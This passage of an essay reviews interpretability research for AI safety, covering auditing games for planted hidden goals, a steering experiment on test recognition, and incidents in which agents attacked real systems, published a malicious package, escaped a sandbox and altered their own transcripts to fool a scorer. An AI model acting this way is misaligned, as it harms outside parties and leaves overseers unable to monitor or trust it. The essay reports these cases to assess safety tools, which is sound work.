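Methods used for discovery also need baselines. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets contained text by people and by ChatGPT, and an autoencoder feature that separated the two responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. The researchers later found that they could have discovered this without an autoencoder. When they ran an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation. The autoencoder's remaining advantage was mostly convenience, since public websites already provide labels for its features, and a single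 classifier can't be broken down into separate features in the same way.

### Judging research by what it lets people do

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a broader standard than beating a baseline. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings lead people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. For example, a developer might retrain a model, a doctor might overrule one, or a regulator might demand a particular audit.

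Research can be rated on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from "This could inform safety research" at the low end to a procedure that an engineer could follow at the high end. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A detailed proposal that nobody has tried would score high on concreteness and low on validation.

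One of their examples that scores high on both is a study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to grandmasters. The result would be hard to dismiss as an artifact of the analysis, because people outside the field learned something they could use.

Orgad and colleagues want methods that change a model's behaviour to be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, because comparing interpretability methods only with each other can't show whether they beat these simpler options. They also want evidence that the method works in other settings and leaves unrelated abilities intact. When an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, researchers should test it on those people, since explanations don't reliably improve decisions. Few researchers have a strong incentive to do any of this, because a new method is enough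 to get a paper accepted at journals and conferences. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

A paper's score may change a lot over time. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the blocks of neurons in a transformer as a memory, in which each neuron recognises a pattern in the text and adds related information to the output. They recommended no action, so Orgad and colleagues rank the paper low on both dimensions. But other researchers used the idea to develop methods for editing individual facts in a model, and those methods rank high on both. A funder who ranked papers on these dimensions in 2021 could have turned down the work that made the later methods possible. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is necessary and don't ask every paper to be actionable immediately.

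### When a proxy stops working

Proxy tasks become less reliable measures once people optimise for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model states outright that it is going to lie. It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss a model that deceives strategically. Auditing games, the team's own favourite kind of proxy, have a similar weakness. In one well-known game, the players could search training documents, a small share of which were obviously suspicious, so they could do much of the audit with a good search tool. A real developer might have no such documents to search.

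Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly looking for ways a proxy could differ from the real goal. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) supports their approach but thinks this advice is not detailed enough, because it does not tell researchers how to recognise that a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Researchers could spend months on the wrong problem before finding out.

Held-out tests offer some protection. Smith and colleagues would have missed most of the autoencoder's weakness if they had trained and tested on the same jailbreaks. But the jailbreaks they held back were already public, and nobody can hold back examples of a form of deception that no model has shown yet. Ambitious researchers face the problem too, since reconstruction error was also a proxy, and the field optimised it for more than a year before checking whether it tracked anything useful.

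### Success without understanding

A method can also pass a good test without teaching people anything about the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic researchers put themselves at a disadvantage by taking on the extra work of studying a model's internals and then competing against methods that don't need it. Projects survive if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better, and over time researchers come to judge their work by the metric instead of by what they learned.

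The post's example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activations that produced it, and the describing model can mention thoughts that the activations don't contain. If a safety team used the method to check whether a model suspected it was being tested, the describing model could make up the suspicion.

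The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. Someone who thinks they know why a model behaves as it does can predict what a change to the prompt or the activations will do, and then make the change. In the shutdown case, the explanation implied that a clearer instruction would solve the problem, and it did. The answer is only partial because a network that nobody understands can also make good predictions.

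On other tasks, the DeepMind team accepts success without understanding. It does not count the repair of the Sonnet 4.5 tests as interpretability, since the researchers used the model's internals to control it rather than to explain it. The post about the trap calls only for people to be honest about which of the two they are pursuing. The DeepMind team already is, so the remaining disagreement is over how much a field loses when it stops pursuing understanding that has no immediate use.

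### Discoveries that nobody planned

A commenter below the DeepMind post thought the loss could be very large. The commenter argued that important breakthroughs often come from curiosity, and that their uses are nearly impossible to explain in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have said how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. A researcher who considers only plans with a clear path to a benefit within ten years would never start work like theirs.

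The discovery of induction heads is a small example of interpretability research bringing an unplanned benefit. Researchers found them while trying to understand how transformers work, not while looking for a new architecture. Potts, who also worked on AxBench, points out that the discovery later led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Orgad and colleagues say it directly influenced the design of one of them, Mamba. But the benefit was a more capable model, which some safety researchers would consider a drawback.

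Another commenter replied that most progress comes from many modest improvements. Amer answers that Newton wasn't short of time, whereas safety researchers may have only a few years before much more powerful systems arrive. The examples of Newton and Darwin also can't show how often following curiosity works, because people remember them for succeeding and there is no comparable list of those who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

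Nanda and colleagues concede that the objection might be right and that their team disagrees about it. They think some people should do basic research without a task in mind, but expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it. They also allow longer time limits in areas where results come slowly. Even so, Darwin spent about twenty years on natural selection before publishing it, which is probably longer than any version of the time limit would have allowed.

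### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao's case for the ambitious programme rests only on the claim that safety techniques are more likely to survive a change of models if people understand them, not on lucky discoveries. For example, the linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect on jailbreaks it wasn't trained on, but nobody knows exactly what it detects. If the next model represents harmful requests differently, the developer can retrain the probe, provided they have examples of the requests that matter. For a kind of harm that nobody has examples of, they couldn't tell whether the probe still worked. Someone who knew how the old model detected harm could look for the same mechanism in the new one, and would have a reason to worry if it was missing.

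Nanda and colleagues expect the first really dangerous systems to be fairly like today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. If those systems are very different, a detailed explanation of a present-day model may not carry over either. The researchers suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for their main behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. They are willing to use the structure and leave the messy rules unexplained. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

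Gao's argument is strongest where that tail could contain something dangerous. A partial explanation can help a developer find a problem, as in the repair of Anthropic's tests, but it can't rule out others. That would take something much closer to a complete explanation, which prompting and linear probes can't provide, however well they do on benchmarks.

The two sides agree on more than their essays suggest. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious research to stop, and say they would gladly use a very complex method if it verifiably did better on an important task. Comparisons on practical tasks haven't yet given Gao's programme a fair test. Those from 2025 and 2026 tested sparse autoencoders, which only partly explain a model, and nobody yet has a complete explanation of a large model to compare with a linear probe.

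## What has it contributed to judging whether a model is safe?

A finding from inside a model counts as a contribution here if it matters for safety, if behavioural tests missed it or would have taken more effort to find it, and if it changed a decision, such as whether to redesign a test, restrict a model or delay its release. Outsiders can rarely confirm the last condition, because developers seldom publish what they would have done without the finding. That condition is also a little strict, since evidence that supports releasing a model can be useful even if the developer would have released it anyway.

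### Searching for a planted goal

The organisers of an auditing game know what they have hidden, so they can tell whether the auditors were right. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training in ways the developers didn't intend). They instilled it with written documents, then trained the model to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

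It's unclear from that success how much looking inside the model helped, since players could also get far by searching the training documents. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that doesn't require access to activations. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant.

Another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, used models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access, which shows auditors only a model's outputs, was not enough to identify these models.

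People who know the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents that described it and through example conversations. Combining these with a weaker or a stronger method of training the model not to confess produced 56 models.

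The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second language model writes the beginnings of many different texts, and the target model continues them outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three uses activations.

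Five set-ups gave the agent a tool that reads or changes activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
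| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The tools behind these averages performed very differently. Steering the target towards honesty cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. On the easiest models, in the first row, the other four internal tools averaged about 51%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any kind of model. The most useful internal tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a different kind of steering.

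Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The chat-only agent missed this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits. The agent found it in 8 of 16 when it could use features about AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions. However, it succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

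An agent can also fail to use the right clue when a tool provides it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become rarer as agents improve. But behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training, so the benchmark could also overstate how well the tools work.

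### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined a problem that nobody had planted. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised measured misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives further details from the model's system card, the report on abilities and safety that Anthropic publishes with a model. The test used 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Without the suppression, it misbehaved in none of them, and in more than 80% it mentioned that it suspected a test.

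The researchers looked for directions that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing the model's activations on a text that introduces a scenario as fictional with those on a text that introduces it as real. When they steered against these directions, the model mentioned tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% with some directions, though most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Steering against random directions had neither effect, so the change didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

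The experiment is good evidence that recognising the test was one cause of the perfect score. The transcripts showed that the model suspected a test, but not how much this suspicion affected its score. The internal work therefore added safety-relevant evidence that the behavioural test did not provide.

The 8% figure is less reliable. It is close to the highest result from several settings, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate an effect. Zero cases in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so some of the milder settings are hard to distinguish from no change. The figure also doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because most users don't try to elicit misbehavior and nobody steers the model during their conversations.

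The experiment also doesn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. The finding changed how far Anthropic could trust its own test but gave little reason to hold back the model, and the company released it.

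### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's researchers have since used internal analysis to investigate behaviour that had already done harm. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

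In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic at first took this reasoning largely at face value. It reported in July that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company later regretted making such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Interpretability researchers want to be able to determine what a model believes in cases like this.

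Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's view came from behavioural experiments, however. The investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in only 1% of its actions. The investigators also went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these trials, up from about 11%, the model acknowledged that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real made it abandon the original route.

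The investigators then looked inside the model with two tools:

- A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences.
- The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation, the autoencoder described the model's activations as if the environment were real. Representations of words such as "perhaps" and "probably" were also slightly more common when the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control).

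The 19% could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the autoencoder's descriptions can be false, and the model was looking at real websites, so the descriptions may partly reflect what was on those sites.

A second result has a similar weakness. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could cause harm, 2,430 of its answers said the actions were harmless and the environment was simulated. In 103 of these (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description like "building a justification" may only describe the text.

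The investigators had a better control for an internal research model involved in a different incident. They found rationalisation signals in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. Still, Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own, and trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than either internal tool.

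These incidents also show the limits of the audits in Anthropic's system cards. Earlier cards had described milder forms of the same biased reasoning and recklessness, but the company's pre-release audits did not reveal that the problem could be this severe. The incidents themselves prompted Anthropic to change its safety practice by adding behavioural tests that recreate them.

Another investigation followed a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge, AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of these 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

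Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could greater awareness of being tested. A version of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment might help settle this. If the newer models became much more aggressive once researchers suppressed their recognition of tests, better training could not be the whole explanation.

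### Problems that people solved from the outside

In August 2025, Potts wrote that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, although he was optimistic about the long run. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and traced the causes by informal analysis. OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit for sycophancy or used one in the repair.

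If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to break down eventually. They did break down soon afterwards, in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

A more recent incident supports Potts's choice for the near term. In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Henry, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's contains the word "interpretability". OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted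 its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Henry's lesson from the incident is instead that nobody tried to read the model's internals. METR could not even query the main model involved. The agents had also looked for ways to edit their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor that reads activations would not depend on the transcripts being accurate.

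Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed what Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. But another kind of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. So the failure of one external method doesn't prove that developers need interpretability.

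### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described how Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from full decomposition to nearer-term safety work. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Anthropic's researchers now concentrate on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. They also continue some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

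One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, according to its system card. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's thinking happens only in its activations, people who read its transcripts will miss more. The team therefore wants to improve and use monitors that read activations directly.

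A simple version of such a monitor could look for concepts that seem unrelated to the task. If a model represented ideas from bioengineering while writing a cake recipe, that would be worth checking even if the recipe looked normal.

Lindsey's other main reason is the growing number of incidents in which Claude and other models have attacked real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers need to find out why these happened and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also hopes to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour.

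It is too early to judge the results. In the PyPI case, Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The best lead came from a training experiment in which adding more alignment exercises reduced the bias. The new priorities are a reasonable response to the need for better investigations, but the published investigations don't yet show that interpretability can supply the missing explanations.

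The change of direction could count as evidence against the old programme, because the team would have had less reason to leave it if they had expected a complete decomposition soon. But Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, and a long-term project can be worthwhile even if it helps no one in the next 18 months.

### Why a clean audit is weak evidence

An auditor who suspects a hidden goal can test that suspicion. In the AuditBench case about regulation, the agent got an idea from the features and confirmed it by asking the model about particular laws. One confirmed example is enough to show that a problem is present, but to rule out any problem, the auditor would have to exclude every goal the model might have, in every form it might take and on every input that might trigger it.

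Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that an audit detects it 58% of the time, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, and wrongly flags 1% of models without one. Among 1,000 models, auditors would flag 58 of the 100 with a hidden goal and 9 of the other 900. A flagged model would have an 87% chance of having a hidden goal. But 42 of the 933 models that passed would also have one, so a clean result would only lower the risk from 10% to 4.5%.

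On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that detection rate, a clean result would lower the risk of a hidden goal only to about 8%, while a flagged model would still have a 71% chance of having one.

Nobody knows which detection rate to use for a real model. Researchers can measure how often they find goals they planted, but a goal that emerged by itself might be harder to find. AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behavior.

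Neel Nanda made the general argument in his 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He was optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He didn't expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. But he thought interpretability was valuable enough for the less powerful systems that come first to justify the investment.

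Nanda saw interpretability as one layer among several, useful if it catches some problems that the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of problems and a monitor that reads activations misses 70%. If the two fail independently, only 28% of problems escape both, but if the monitor catches only problems that the tests also catch, 40% still escape.

It is unclear how independent current internal tools are of the transcript. The autoencoder that described Mythos 5 as "building a justification" may have picked up the same text that a person could read there. A model could also learn to evade a monitor. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Bailey and colleagues cut a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. Developers control the training, so they could accidentally teach a model to evade a probe by penalising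 it whenever the probe raised an alarm.

An internal analysis that finds no problems can do harm if people trust it too much. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding as one risk of using interpretability for safety. If a developer drops a behavioural test because the model's internals look fine, the model may be less safe than it would have been without any internal analysis.

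### Amodei's target for 2027

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In early December 2026, that deadline was a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether he meant the start or the end of 2027.

The published evidence suggests that interpretability is not close to establishing whether a model is safe. Even on AuditBench's easiest group of models, the agent's average success rate with internal tools was below 50%, and that includes successes it could have achieved just by chatting with the model. Many of the hidden behaviours were also much simpler than a deceptive plan. Anthropic may have better tools than it has published, but its audits still did not reveal how severely Mythos 5 could misbehave.

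The target would be hard to verify even with much better tools. Checking whether they detect "most model problems" requires knowing how many problems there are, which is known only when the problems are planted. A developer could look at the problems discovered later and count how many its internal tools had flagged before release. This would leave out undiscovered problems, but it would test the tools on problems that arose naturally.

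The team's new priorities may bring it closer to Amodei's target than a complete decomposition would have in the same time, since a monitor can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. For now, Anthropic has responded to the danger in another way, by pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's stated reason was that safety and security measures need to keep up with the pace of development.
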